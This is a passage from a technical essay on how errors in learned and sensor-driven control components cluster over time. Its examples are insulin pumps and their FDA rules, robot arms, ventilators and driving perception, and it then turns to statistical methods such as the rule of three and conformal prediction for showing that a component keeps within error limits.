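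Suppose the same arm is already touching a person and presses 10 newtons harder for every millimetre it moves forward. One wrong command adds 50 newtons, and ten add 500. If the safe maximum is 100 newtons, the arm can make at most two errors in a row. At 1 metre a second, a single error adds 200 newtons, so it can't safely make any. Later correct commands can't undo an injury, though a softer or slower arm would have more margin.

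Dropping an object is similar. If the gripper lets go for 0.02 seconds, the object falls only 2 millimetres and the fingers may still catch it. After 0.2 seconds it has fallen 20 centimetres. In DAgger's bound, u is small while the arm moves freely and very large once a glass has left the gripper. Training on the learner's own mistakes can make a drop less likely, but it can't teach the robot to recover from one that breaks the glass.

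One limit for the whole task would therefore be too strict for free movement or too loose for contact. An engineer could tighten the limit and shorten the chunks as the gripper approaches an object or a person. Goyal offers some support for this idea by showing that a network could predict from camera images and the robot's joint measurements whether an error would grow during a chunk, although it was less successful at predicting the effect of replanning.

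For some tasks, no window limit is enough. Suppose a sanding robot removes 0.1 millimetres too much material with each error. A (1, 100) limit allows ten errors in 1,000 steps, which remove a millimetre, and the good steps between them don't put material back. The specification then needs a cap on total errors in the job.

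## Medicine: insulin delivery and other closed-loop devices

Like the sanding robot, an insulin pump can't undo its earlier steps by taking correct ones later. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it as a drug. Too little leaves glucose high, which usually does damage over days or years, while too much can cause confusion, seizures or even death within hours.

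In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* cites a 2025 analysis of 65 randomised trials with 3,623 participants, in which automated delivery increased the time in this range by about 12 percentage points on average.

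### A window of 48 readings

Insulin from a pump acts slowly and keeps lowering glucose for around four hours. *Diabetes Technology* notes that measuring glucose under the skin adds another delay, which is why many algorithms predict future glucose instead of reacting only to the latest reading. The pump can't withdraw a dose, only withhold later ones, though the patient can eat sugar if she is awake. Dual-hormone systems can also deliver glucagon, which raises glucose.

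The sensor takes 48 readings in four hours, and a dose given after the first reading is still acting at the last. A limit on errors therefore has to cover at least 48 readings. The 55-frame window for the stationary car had a similar number of steps but lasted only 5.5 seconds.

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 48 mg/dL, evenly over the next 48 readings. Her glucose starts at 120 mg/dL, and her preset background dose would keep it there. The table shows what happens if wrong readings change her doses and the algorithm doesn't compensate afterwards.

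| Wrong readings in four hours | Effect on each dose | Net overdose | Lowest glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 units too much | 1.5 units | 48 |
| 12 in a row | 0.1 units too much | 1.2 units | 62 |
| 12, at every fourth reading | 0.1 units too much | 1.2 units | 62 |
| 12 in a row | 0.05 units too much | 0.6 units | 91 |
| 48 | alternately 0.05 too much and too little | none | 119 |

Twelve small overdoses lower her glucose to 62 mg/dL whether they occur within one hour or over four. One large overdose is worse than all twelve, and if the errors alternate in direction, every reading can be wrong with almost no effect. The number of wrong readings is therefore a poor measure of her safety. It would be more useful to cap the net overdose in any four hours, here at about one unit, because her glucose can fall only 50 mg/dL before it reaches the lower limit of 70. Underdoses need a separate,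 looser limit because high glucose takes longer to do harm.

She also needs time to recover before the next errors. Suppose her background dose is 0.8 units an hour. If correct readings return right after the 12 consecutive overdoses of 0.1 units, and the algorithm withholds all insulin for 90 minutes, her glucose falls only to 102. This estimate is optimistic, because insulin takes a while to start working, and withholding it takes just as long to have an effect.

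An algorithm can limit the harm from a persistent sensor error by tracking the insulin it has already delivered, so that it doesn't repeatedly correct the same high reading. If the sensor reads 40 mg/dL too high all night, such an algorithm will settle the patient's true glucose at about 80 mg/dL instead of the target of 120, which is still within range. If the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too high, it would hold her glucose at about 60, which is too low.

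### How sensor errors follow one another

Glucose-sensor errors tend to persist. In 2008 Marc Breton and Boris Kovatchev described them with an autoregressive model, in which each error carries over part of the previous one. Poor calibration can make a sensor read high or low for days. The delay in measuring glucose under the skin also causes errors for as long as glucose keeps changing. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and the sensor lags by 10 minutes, it reads 20 mg/dL too high throughout the fall, when the patient least needs more insulin.

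Averaging readings is much less useful when errors persist from one reading to the next. Users of the Dexcom G7, a common glucose monitor, should interpret its results from trends and several sequential readings, according to the intended-use statement in Innolitics's database of FDA files (2024). This protects well against an isolated error. Suppose a typical error is 15 mg/dL and the algorithm averages six readings, or half an hour's worth. The typical error of the average is 6 mg/dL if the errors are independent, but 14 mg/dL if each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before.

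Pressure on the sensor causes another kind of burst. A patient who rolls onto the sensor in her sleep can get falsely low readings until she moves. The algorithm then withholds insulin, which is the safer mistake. If it withholds 0.8 units an hour for two hours, her glucose eventually reaches 197 mg/dL, about 77 mg/dL higher than it should be.

The end of the burst may be more dangerous than the burst itself. When she rolls off the sensor, its readings return to the true value, perhaps climbing from 60 to 120 in 15 minutes. Such a sharp rise resembles the start of a meal, and an algorithm that misclassifies it as one could give her a large dose of insulin while she sleeps. The harm would come after the readings were correct again, as with the car that treated a rediscovered vehicle as new.

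Sensors and radio links also drop out. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports a trial in which 36 adults used an automated system at home for 12 days. The system increased the median time in range from 61 to 69 percent, even though it was operational only 90.2 percent of the time. The outages totaled about 28 hours per person. They could have been some 340 separate five-minute gaps, which would hardly matter, or included a whole day without automation.

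The Omnipod 5, a commercial system, in effect sets a limit on consecutive missed sensor readings. According to Innolitics' copy of its FDA file, the system enters a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data, or about four readings. In this mode the patient gets no more than her preset background insulin, and full automation resumes with the next valid reading. The rule limits only the length of each gap, so a sensor that delivered one reading every 15 minutes would lose two readings in three without triggering it.

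The preset dose is a reasonable fallback, since the pump would deliver it without automation. But it is set for a patient with no earlier overdose still acting. Suppose the example patient receives the 12 overdoses, the sensor then drops out for two hours, and the pump keeps delivering the full preset dose. Her glucose falls to 74 before withholding insulin can stop the fall, compared with 102 if correct readings had returned right after the overdoses. As in the example of the plant with one number, separate limits on errors and misses would not account for this combination.

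### What US rules require of a glucose monitor

In the United States, a glucose monitor that feeds an insulin algorithm normally has to meet 21 CFR 862.1355, a regulation the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). The manufacturer compares the monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. The rule sets seven accuracy rates for adults.

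| Monitor's reading | Allowed difference from blood glucose | Share that must be within it |
|---|---|---|
| below 70 mg/dL | 15 mg/dL | 85% |
| 70 to 180 | 15% | 70% |
| above 180 | 15% | 80% |
| below 70 | 40 mg/dL | 98% |
| 70 to 180 | 40% | 99% |
| above 180 | 40% | 99% |
| any | 20% | 87% |

The lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval has to exceed each figure, so a monitor's result in the study must be somewhat better than the figure itself. The monitor must also never make either of two errors: reading below 70 when blood glucose is above 180, or reading above 180 when blood glucose is below 70. Prohibiting the second error rules out the readings most likely to cause a severe insulin overdose, at least in the study.

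None of these requirements limits the pattern of errors. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes takes 2,880 in ten days. If all of them are between 70 and 180, 28 can be off by more than 40 percent and 99 percent will still be within the limit. The patient would probably not notice 28 errors scattered over ten days, but 28 in a row would last two hours and 20 minutes.

A product could meet the accuracy rates even if a small group of its sensors were bad. Suppose one sensor in 200 always reads 80 percent too high and all the others are accurate. Then 99.5 percent of readings are within the limits, and the product would meet all seven rates in a large enough study. The absolute bars might not catch the bad sensors either, because a true value of 69 would appear as 124. An algorithm aiming for 120 would hold anyone wearing a bad sensor at about 67. The rule also requires checks during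 manufacturing, which might find such sensors first.

Confidence intervals also depend on how errors cluster. If a sensor's errors persist, 48 readings from that sensor are much weaker evidence than one reading from each of 48 sensors. The rule doesn't specify how manufacturers should allow for this.

Two other requirements do concern time, and the first limits errors in the trend. The monitor may show glucose rising faster than 1 mg/dL a minute when it is really falling faster than 2, or the reverse, in no more than 1 percent of measurements. This is a good error to limit because 20 minutes of such a false trend moves the reading at least 60 mg/dL relative to true glucose. But the limit is again a percentage, so it doesn't distinguish four separate five-minute errors from one 20-minute run. A sensor with a constant error also meets this requirement, since its trend is correct.

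The other requirement is that manufacturers show the monitor "does not allow clinically significant gaps" that would stop a connected device from working as intended. This comes closest to a limit on consecutive misses, although it includes no number, presumably because different devices can tolerate different gaps. Manufacturers must also state in the labelling how often gaps occurred in the study and how long they lasted, which an engineer would need to know to check a limit on misses. They don't have to publish the same information about runs of wrong readings. They already have some of it, since they compare readings with blood samples over time, so FDA could ask for it without requiring an entirely new kind of study.

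### Rules for the dosing algorithm

A second regulation, 21 CFR 862.1356, covers the algorithm that calculates the dose. It appears in FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) and contains no numerical limit on errors of any kind. Several of its requirements nevertheless bear on error patterns:

- The manufacturer has to specify how well a sensor must perform before the algorithm may use it.
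- Treatment has to remain safe when communication with the sensor or pump fails, and when it returns.
- The algorithm has to keep working safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds.
- The device has to store a record of its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections.

A pattern limit fits most naturally in the requirement to specify the sensor's performance. A manufacturer could state, for example, that the algorithm is safe only if false readings never add more than one unit of insulin in four hours. The rule allows such a statement but doesn't require it. The requirement about out-of-bounds data does little to guard against wrong readings, because a false reading of 190 is well within the range any algorithm has to accept.

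Both regulations remain in use. In February 2026, FDA listed Dexcom's G7 under the monitor rule (*510(k) Clearance Letter* to Dexcom, 2026) and Medtronic's low-glucose prediction software under the algorithm rule (*510(k) Clearance Letter* to Medtronic, 2026).

Two documents apply to closed-loop medical devices in general. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) advises manufacturers on designing and testing devices that take measurements from a patient's body and adjust treatment automatically. As guidance, it can't set a binding limit on error patterns. It makes no specific recommendations on machine learning and suggests that manufacturers discuss such algorithms with the agency case by case.

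The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers learned controllers, since the scope of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2007) includes neural networks alongside linear, adaptive and fuzzy controllers. The standard's requirements concern the development process, from analysis and design to verification and validation, so the manufacturer would normally set any number for tolerable errors in its own specification for a particular device. The introduction to IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the current consolidated edition, warns that classical software validation can be insufficient to ensure acceptable risk under all clinical conditions.

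### Neural networks that choose the dose

In 2024 Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia published a trial in which a neural network chose the insulin dose. They had trained the network to copy an existing algorithm, using about 4.5 million simulated days of that algorithm running. UVA's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* quotes Kovatchev as calling this the first clinical trial of a data-driven artificial pancreas.

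Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes took part. Each spent two supervised sessions of 20 hours in a hotel, one with the network and one with the original algorithm, in random order. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, report these results in their review of seven randomised trials:

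| | Neural network | Original algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 86.08% | 87.25% |
| Time below 70 | 1.88% | 1.79% |
| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 130.0 | 132.3 |
| Time to calculate a dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

There were no adverse events. The network was meant to save computing power so that a small device such as a pump could run it, and nobody expected it to control glucose better.

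Another advantage of copying an algorithm is that errors are clearly defined. When the researchers ran both programs on the same inputs, the doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. Even if the network always gave the larger dose, the excess would total 0.12 units in four hours and lower the example patient's glucose by 6 mg/dL. On average, then, the copying errors are negligible compared with the sensor's. But the network also copies the original's response to a falsely high reading, so comparing the two can't reveal an overdose that both would give.

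The trial was far too short to show how often dangerous clusters occur. Its fifteen 20-hour sessions contain 75 separate four-hour windows. If one window in 25 led to a serious event, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 75. This calculation assumes that the windows are independent, but windows from the same person are not.

A later trial, by Pryor and colleagues, tested AIDANET, a network that takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for its predecessor. Six adults used their own commercial systems for one week and AIDANET for another while living normally. Using AIDANET without entering meals, they spent 67.7 percent of the time in the target glucose range and 1.6 percent below 70 mg/dL. The researchers designed this as a feasibility study and didn't statistically test the differences between the two weeks.

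In a comparison on past data, 99 percent of AIDANET's small doses were within 0.0317 units of what the original algorithm would have given. Safety is hard to judge from this figure. If every dose over four hours were too high by that amount, the excess would total 1.5 units, enough to lower the example patient's glucose by 73 mg/dL. If some doses were too high and others too low, the differences would mostly cancel out. With a dose every five minutes, the other 1 percent is about one dose every eight hours, and the figure doesn't limit how much that dose could differ. The largest net difference over any four hours would have been more informative, and the researchers could calculate it from the same data. Reassuringly, the doses didn't differ at all when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

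Other systems use a network for only part of the job. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, tested a network that detects meals and recommends a dose for them, while a conventional algorithm handles the rest. It detected 83.3 percent of meals, after an average of 25.9 minutes, and 16.6 percent of its detections were false.

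A pump that doses for a falsely detected meal can't take the insulin back, whereas a car that brakes for a phantom object can release the brakes. If the example patient received three units for a meal she didn't eat, her glucose would eventually fall by 144 mg/dL unless something offset the dose. The pump would have to withhold her background insulin for almost four hours to do so. Even a limit of one false detection in 48 readings would be too loose, so the designer also has to cap the size of the dose. Failing to detect a meal is less urgent because the conventional algorithm can respond as glucose rises.

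A network can also serve as a safety check. In a trial by Jacobs and colleagues, an algorithm adjusted insulin doses for exercise, and a network suspended insulin when it predicted low glucose. Both systems in the trial had this safety layer, so the comparison can't show how much it helped. In PEPPER, an adaptive calculator for mealtime doses, safety limits constrained a median of 5 percent of recommendations, and users accepted a median of 87 percent. Users can act as monitors by rejecting strange recommendations, but a sleeping patient can't do this for a fully automated pump.

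Rodrigues and colleagues found no increase in severe low glucose or other serious events in any of the seven trials, but they stress that the trials were small and short and differed widely. The evidence supports the view that these systems work under ordinary conditions. It provides little information about how they handle a bad sensor or an unusual night, which may happen only once in thousands of patient-days.

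### Why one limit won't fit every patient

A cap of one unit in four hours is specific to the example patient. If one unit lowers a small child's glucose by 150 mg/dL, a third of a unit uses up the same 50 mg/dL margin. An adult whose glucose falls by only 20 mg/dL per unit could tolerate 2.5 units. Engineers can account for some of this variation by expressing the limit as a fall in glucose and scaling it to each person. *Diabetes Technology* mentions that predictive algorithms already use patient-specific parameters, so a personal limit could use them too.

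Changes within one person are harder to allow for. *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system* lists dynamics that vary over time among the problems an algorithm must overcome. Exercise, for instance, can strengthen insulin's effect. If it doubles the effect, each unit lowers the example patient's glucose by 96 mg/dL, and her tolerable overdose falls from one unit to about half a unit.

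The Omnipod 5 has a setting for such periods that reduces insulin delivery and raises the target to 150 mg/dL. With her glucose at 150, the example patient has 80 mg/dL to spare instead of 50, and can tolerate about 0.8 units during exercise. The setting thus restores most of the lost margin, provided that she remembers to turn it on.

The correct dose is uncertain as well. In *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive Control* (2022), a program adjusted each participant's settings over 13 weeks. It raised the carbohydrate ratio, the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, by a median of 45 percent. For someone who starts with one unit per 10 grams, the dose for a 60-gram meal would drop from 6 units to about 4.1. That 1.9-unit difference is nearly twice the overdose that the example patient can tolerate, but the adjusted settings didn't significantly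 improve time in range. The rest of the loop may have made up for much of the difference. If so, an engineer who counted every departure from one "correct" mealtime dose as an error would count many harmless departures.

An engineer could set the error limit to suit the most sensitive patient at her most sensitive moment. That limit would be safe for everyone, but most people would lose automation over errors they could easily tolerate. Since automation improves glucose control on average, an overcautious limit also does medical harm.

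### Anaesthesia and ventilation

Other closed-loop devices act much faster. The FDA's examples include ventilators that adjust oxygen based on a patient's blood-oxygen reading, and machines that adjust an anaesthetic based on exhaled gas or electrical signals from the brain.

Suppose a ventilator takes a reading every second, and the patient's oxygen saturation falls by one percentage point every five seconds when the oxygen supply is too low. If the sensor falsely reports a normal level, saturation drops from 97 to 90 percent in 35 readings. The insulin window has a similar number of readings, 48, but they span four hours instead of about half a minute. If saturation recovers just as quickly once the ventilator supplies enough oxygen, it takes five correct readings to regain the percentage point lost over five wrong ones.

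For this ventilator, a limit on consecutive errors with a minimum recovery time makes sense, as it did for the plant with one number. Spacing out the errors protects the patient, whereas a cap on their total over four hours would be almost meaningless. Anaesthetics fall in between. A patient breathes out an anaesthetic gas once the machine stops supplying it, but an injected drug stays in the body until it redistributes or breaks down.

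The errors come in bursts here too. A blood-oxygen probe that slips off a finger stays off until somebody puts it back, and electrical surgical tools can disturb brain-signal readings for as long as the surgeon uses them. But in an operating theatre, a clinician is usually close enough to take over within seconds, so an alarm is a much better fallback than it is for someone asleep at home with an insulin pump. This fallback works only if the clinician notices that the machine is wrong, and FDA lists automation bias, the tendency to believe automated information without checking it, among the hazards of these devices.

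## Showing that a learned component keeps within a limit

A car can stop behind a stationary vehicle if its detector misses that vehicle in at most 13 of 55 frames, but someone has to show that the detector stays within this (13, 55) limit. A scheduler can often guarantee a similar limit on missed deadlines, whereas most of the evidence for a neural network has to come from tests.

A test can only bound how often the detector exceeds the limit of 13 misses in 55 frames. It cannot prove that the detector will never exceed it, because however long the test, the next vehicle may look unlike any in the recordings.

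### The rule of three

Suppose the detector breaks the limit in a fraction p of approaches to a stationary vehicle, and the approaches are independent. The chance of seeing no breach in n approaches is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n approaches without a breach, an engineer can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For example, 3,000 approaches without a breach support the claim that the detector breaks the limit in fewer than one approach in 1,000.

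Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the 95 percent means the software would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test if the true rate were worse than the bound.

Salay and colleagues calculated a cautious bound of about one crash in 10,000 approaches to the stationary car. Supporting that figure directly would take 30,000 approaches without a breach, or 15,000 kilometres with a stationary car every 500 metres. This test is feasible and requires no assumption about how misses follow one another within an approach. A single breach would raise the bound to about 4.7/n for n approaches, so the engineer would need nearly 60 percent more approaches to make the same claim.

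Realistic targets are much harder to demonstrate by testing. Gujarati and colleagues give the example of a million self-driving cars that each run for five hours a day, of which fewer than ten should break down in a year because of electromagnetic interference. That allows one breakdown in about 180 million hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would require about 550 million hours of testing without a breakdown.

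### Frames are not separate trials

Counting frames instead of approaches overstates the evidence. Each recording contains many frames, but if one is wrong, the next is often wrong for the same reason, so it adds little evidence.

Suppose each frame's outcome has a correlation r with the one before, and the correlation shrinks by a factor of r with each further frame, as in the two-state error model. For estimating an average error rate, n frames are then worth about n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones, or n/9 when r = 0.8. If a detector is wrong in 1 percent of 10,000 frames, the usual formula, which assumes independent frames, gives a 95 percent range of 0.8 to 1.2 percent for its true error rate. With r = 0.8, the range should be about 0.4 to 1.6 percent.

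The correction is different for a recording with no errors at all. Salako and Zhao use the same two-state model, in which a step is wrong with probability p and an error persists to the next step with probability b. The chance of n correct steps in a row is

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − b)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

When p is small, the rule of three becomes roughly 3/((1 − b)n). After 30,000 correct steps, the bound is one error in 10,000 steps if errors are independent, one in 2,000 if b is 0.8, and one in 100 if b is 0.99. If b is 1, the component is either always right or always wrong, so 30,000 correct steps provide no more evidence than one.

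A long run without errors can therefore favour the explanation with the higher average error rate. Suppose a component either makes independent errors at one step in 10,000, or makes no errors on 99 days out of 100 and fails at every step on the other. If it completes 100,000 correct steps in one day, that result is about 20,000 times more likely under the second explanation, even though the second explanation implies an average error rate a hundred times higher. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that further testing without failures can eventually lower an assessor's confidence, and that in some cases a few failures would have given more confidence than none. In this example, one isolated error would rule out the second explanation.

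### Counting bursts and drives

Failures of conventional control software also come in groups. According to Salako and Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini gave reasons for this in 1996, including that a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state and that the software's surroundings can become steadily more demanding. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a 1997 report for the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood add that a computer short of processing time at one step probably still is at the next. They also point out that a control program's inputs change gradually, so inputs that enter a region where the program fails tend to stay there for several steps.

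Their remedy is to count a whole burst as one event. If bursts are far apart, their starting times are close to independent even though the errors inside them are not. Counting bursts also avoids the misleading figures that come from counting overlapping windows. An hour of video at 10 frames a second contains nearly 36,000 windows of 55 frames, and a single burst of 20 misses breaks the (13, 55) limit in 48 of them. Reporting 48 failures would be misleading because the detector failed once, and reporting that 99.9 percent of windows were fine would be just as misleading.

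Strigini and Littlewood add that if a spacecraft's inertia carries it safely through a short burst, engineers need to know how long bursts last and how often they occur. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues, in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*, likewise define failure over successive steps. La Torre (1997), in *Modelling the Effects of Input Correlation in Iterative Software*, models correlated inputs together with the effects of consecutive failures.

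Assuming independence can make a system look either safer or less safe than it is. Strigini and Littlewood say that correlation during testing leads to optimistic estimates of the failure rate per run. But if that rate is correct and failures are correlated in service, assuming independence makes the estimated chance of a failure-free mission too low. With errors at 1 percent of steps and b = 0.8, the chance of 100 steps without an error is 81 percent, compared with 37 percent for independent errors. For a plant that fails only after a long run of errors, assuming independence makes the estimated chance of a failure-free mission too high.

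For a learned component, a whole encounter or a whole drive is usually a better trial than a single frame. Strigini and Littlewood recommend choosing test runs long enough that one run's outcome doesn't affect the next in real operation. Many short drives are also better than a few long ones if some unknown condition makes certain drives worse. If low sun affects one drive in ten, a test of ten drives has a 35 percent chance of missing it, however long each drive lasts. With 100 drives, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. But 100 drives along one road on one morning would still be close to a single trial.

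### From errors per step to failures per hour

An engineer who can't observe enough breaches can measure errors at single steps and calculate how often they will combine into a breach. Gujarati and colleagues do this for weakly-hard limits. If a step fails with probability P regardless of what happened before, the average number of steps before a loop breaks a (1, 4) limit is

(1 + 3P − 3P² + P³)/(3P² − 3P³ + P⁴)

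For small P this is close to 1/(3P²). A component that is wrong at 1 percent of steps would go about 3,470 steps before its first breach, or nearly six minutes at 10 steps a second. If its errors persist with probability 0.8, the true figure is about 620 steps, or one minute. The gap is much larger for limits that permit longer runs of errors.

They offer three ways to do the calculation. Two of them, one based on martingale theory and one on numerical approximation, require independent steps. The third builds a Markov chain, whose error probabilities can depend on earlier steps, so an engineer could enter a measured value of b, but it is the slowest for long windows.

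Gujarati and colleagues say that the independent model can also cover dependent errors if P is a worst-case bound that applies at every step, which they obtain by assuming peak interference throughout. This is safe only if the bound also applies straight after an error. For a detector whose errors persist with probability 0.8, P would have to be at least 0.8, and the formula then predicts a breach after 2.5 steps on average. That prediction is safe but useless, so the engineer has to model the dependence for learned components.

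### Confusion matrices

A confusion matrix is a table that shows, for each true class of object, how often a classifier gave it each label. *Leveraging Classification Metrics*, the analysis of a car and a pedestrian mentioned in the first section, used such a table to calculate the probability that the car meets a requirement. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter adapted partly from that work, sets out the method:

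1. Write the requirement in temporal logic. For example, the car must stop just before the crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting, and must not stop otherwise.
2. Divide the car's position and speed into a finite number of states, and find which labels would make the controller move the car from one state to another.
3. Add up how often the classifier gives those labels to the true class. The sum is the probability of that move.
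4. Multiply the probabilities along each possible path, then add up the paths that meet the requirement.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given true class, each label is independent of the one before. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 percent of pedestrians, and the car stops in time if at least one of five labels is right. If the labels are independent, the car fails to stop in time about one time in 100,000. If a wrong label is followed by another with probability 0.8, it fails 0.1 × 0.8⁴ of the time, or about one time in 24. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, so engineers can't tell from it which failure rate applies.

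Engineers could fix this by building two matrices from ordered recordings, one for frames that follow a correct label and one for frames that follow a wrong one. The previous label would then become part of the car's state. The chapter also assumes that the surroundings don't change and that the car knows exactly where each object is, and these simplifications may be harder to remove.

The method is still useful for comparing designs. The chapter finds that tuning a detector to recognise as many pedestrians as possible doesn't necessarily make the whole system safer. It also proposes matrices that replace object classes with conditions relevant to the planner, which gives less pessimistic results.

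*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) estimates the chance that a trained network misclassifies an image, with an upper confidence limit. The paper applies this method to obstacle detection on driverless freight trains, where three subsystems must agree or the train falls back to a safe state. It calculates fewer than 10⁻⁷ hazards an hour for trains travelling at up to 120 kilometres an hour. But this figure assumes that the redundant channels fail independently, and the confidence limit for single images does not justify that assumption.

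### Error bounds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a tested error bound to each output without changing the network. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead. An engineer runs it on 99 images that it didn't train on and records the error in each estimate. If the 90th smallest error is 1.2 metres, the system reports every new estimate with a margin of plus or minus 1.2 metres. The true distance should then fall outside that range at most 10 percent of the time.

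A controller can plan for every distance in the range, so a step counts as an error only if the true distance is outside it. The guarantee holds for almost any network, but it requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the images is equally likely. Video violates this requirement. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), the guarantee weakens only slightly if conditions are stable overall and the dependence between steps fades quickly.

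Even a perfect guarantee of this kind applies to one step at a time. A network that is wrong at 10 percent of steps satisfies it whether its errors are scattered or come in runs of 100. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) criticises earlier guarantees for the same reason, and adds that the data often determine when a system makes a decision. For example, a car brakes when the reported distance is short, and the network's error rate at those moments may differ from its average.

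A guarantee that the error probability is 10 percent at every step, regardless of previous outcomes, would limit bursts. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) distinguishes this from a weaker guarantee about the average. Under the stronger guarantee, the probability that five given steps are all wrong would be 1 in 100,000. But *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) says that guaranteed coverage at each step is very difficult to achieve when data are strongly correlated or conditions shift, and that recent methods control the long-run error rate instead.

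### What a long-run error rate permits

In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the range while the system runs. It replaces the fixed target α with a working level α[t], and updates it after each step:

α[t+1] = α[t] + γ(α − e[t])

Here e[t] is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. An error lowers α[t], which makes the next range wider. If α[t] reaches 0, the range includes every possible value.

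*Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (2025) proves a guarantee for a related method that it compares to Gibbs and Candès's. Over T steps, the share of correct ranges differs from the target by at most

2((M + γ)/(Tγ) + (j + 1)/T)

where M is the largest possible error and j reflects how far ahead the method predicts. This difference shrinks toward zero as T grows, but the order of the errors doesn't appear in it.

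A run of 900 correct steps followed by 100 errors exactly meets a long-run error target of 10 percent. Adaptive conformal inference can produce this sequence. If γ is 0.005, the 900 correct steps raise α[t] from 0.1 to 0.55, so the method narrows its ranges to a nominal error rate of 55 percent. If conditions then suddenly get worse, 100 errors in a row would bring α[t] back to 0.1. At 10 steps a second, the car would have no correct range for ten seconds.

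The update rule does imply a loose (m, k) limit. No error can occur once α[t] reaches 0, and α[t] can't rise much above 1, so its net fall over any stretch of steps can be only a little more than 1. Any k steps therefore contain fewer than αk + 1/γ + 1 errors. The table applies this limit to a 10 percent target. The last column shows how many unlimited ranges follow a single error that occurs when α[t] is 0.1.

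| γ | Most errors in a row | Most errors in any 100 steps | Unlimited ranges after one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 223 | no limit | 0 |
| 0.05 | 23 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 12 | 8 |

With γ = 0.5, the method guarantees at most three errors in any ten steps, which many plants could tolerate. But it does so by repeatedly giving the controller an unlimited range, which means the car ahead could be anywhere. Such a range is in effect a detected miss, and the following car needs a fallback for it. The method therefore replaces undetected errors with detected misses, which may be better if the plant can tolerate eight misses in a row.

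*conformalForecast* (2026), which describes a software package for these methods, warns that a correct long-run error rate does not imply "coverage in every local window". *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines how much larger the ranges have to be if they are enlarged whenever the error count gets close to its quota. Such a quota still allows errors to cluster, because 900 correct steps followed by 100 errors would stay within a quota of 10 percent at every step.

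Strongly adaptive methods, which Aadyot Bhatnagar and colleagues brought to conformal prediction in 2023, aim to perform well over every interval. Their guarantee concerns regret, which is how much more loss the method's ranges incur in an interval than the best fixed range would have. The loss grows with the distance between the true value and the edge of the range. With a 10 percent target, it is 0.9d for a true value d metres outside the range and 0.1d for one d metres inside its edge. Twenty consecutive errors of 1 centimetre therefore add the same loss as one error of 20 centimetres.

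For many plants, bounding regret makes more sense than counting errors, but it doesn't give an (m, k) limit. The permitted regret grows roughly with the square root of the interval's length, so the regret permitted per step is about ten times larger over 10 steps than over 1,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest over short windows, which matter most for a fast plant.

All of these online methods also need the true value soon after each step. This is realistic for forecasts, because a car that predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second can check a second later, provided it still detects her. The car usually can't check its estimate of where she is now, and if the detector misses her completely, the method gets no signal to widen its range.

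Correlation also makes it harder to tell whether a method has met its target. Suppose the true value falls inside the range in 85 percent of 1,000 test steps, when the target is 90 percent. If errors are independent, the shortfall is more than five standard errors, and the method has clearly missed its target. With a lag-one correlation of 0.8, the shortfall is less than two standard errors and could easily be chance. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, derive the uncertainty of such results for dependent data. They also show that when dependence is very strong and long-lasting, the results may not follow a normal distribution, so a simple correction like the factor of nine would not be enough.

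### After retraining or a move

Test evidence applies to one version of a component in one set of conditions. If only the mix of conditions changes, engineers can reuse part of the evidence. Strigini and Littlewood suggest measuring reliability separately for each mode of operation and weighting the results by the time spent in each.

Suppose a detector breaks its limit once in 10,000 hours by day and once in 500 hours at night. In a city where a tenth of the driving is at night, it breaks the limit about once in 3,400 hours. If the operator moves the cars to a service where half the driving is at night, the detector will break the limit about once in 950 hours. The operator can calculate this without new tests, but only if the detector performs the same way at night in both places. If the new city has snow and the old one had none, the old tests provide no rate for driving in snow.

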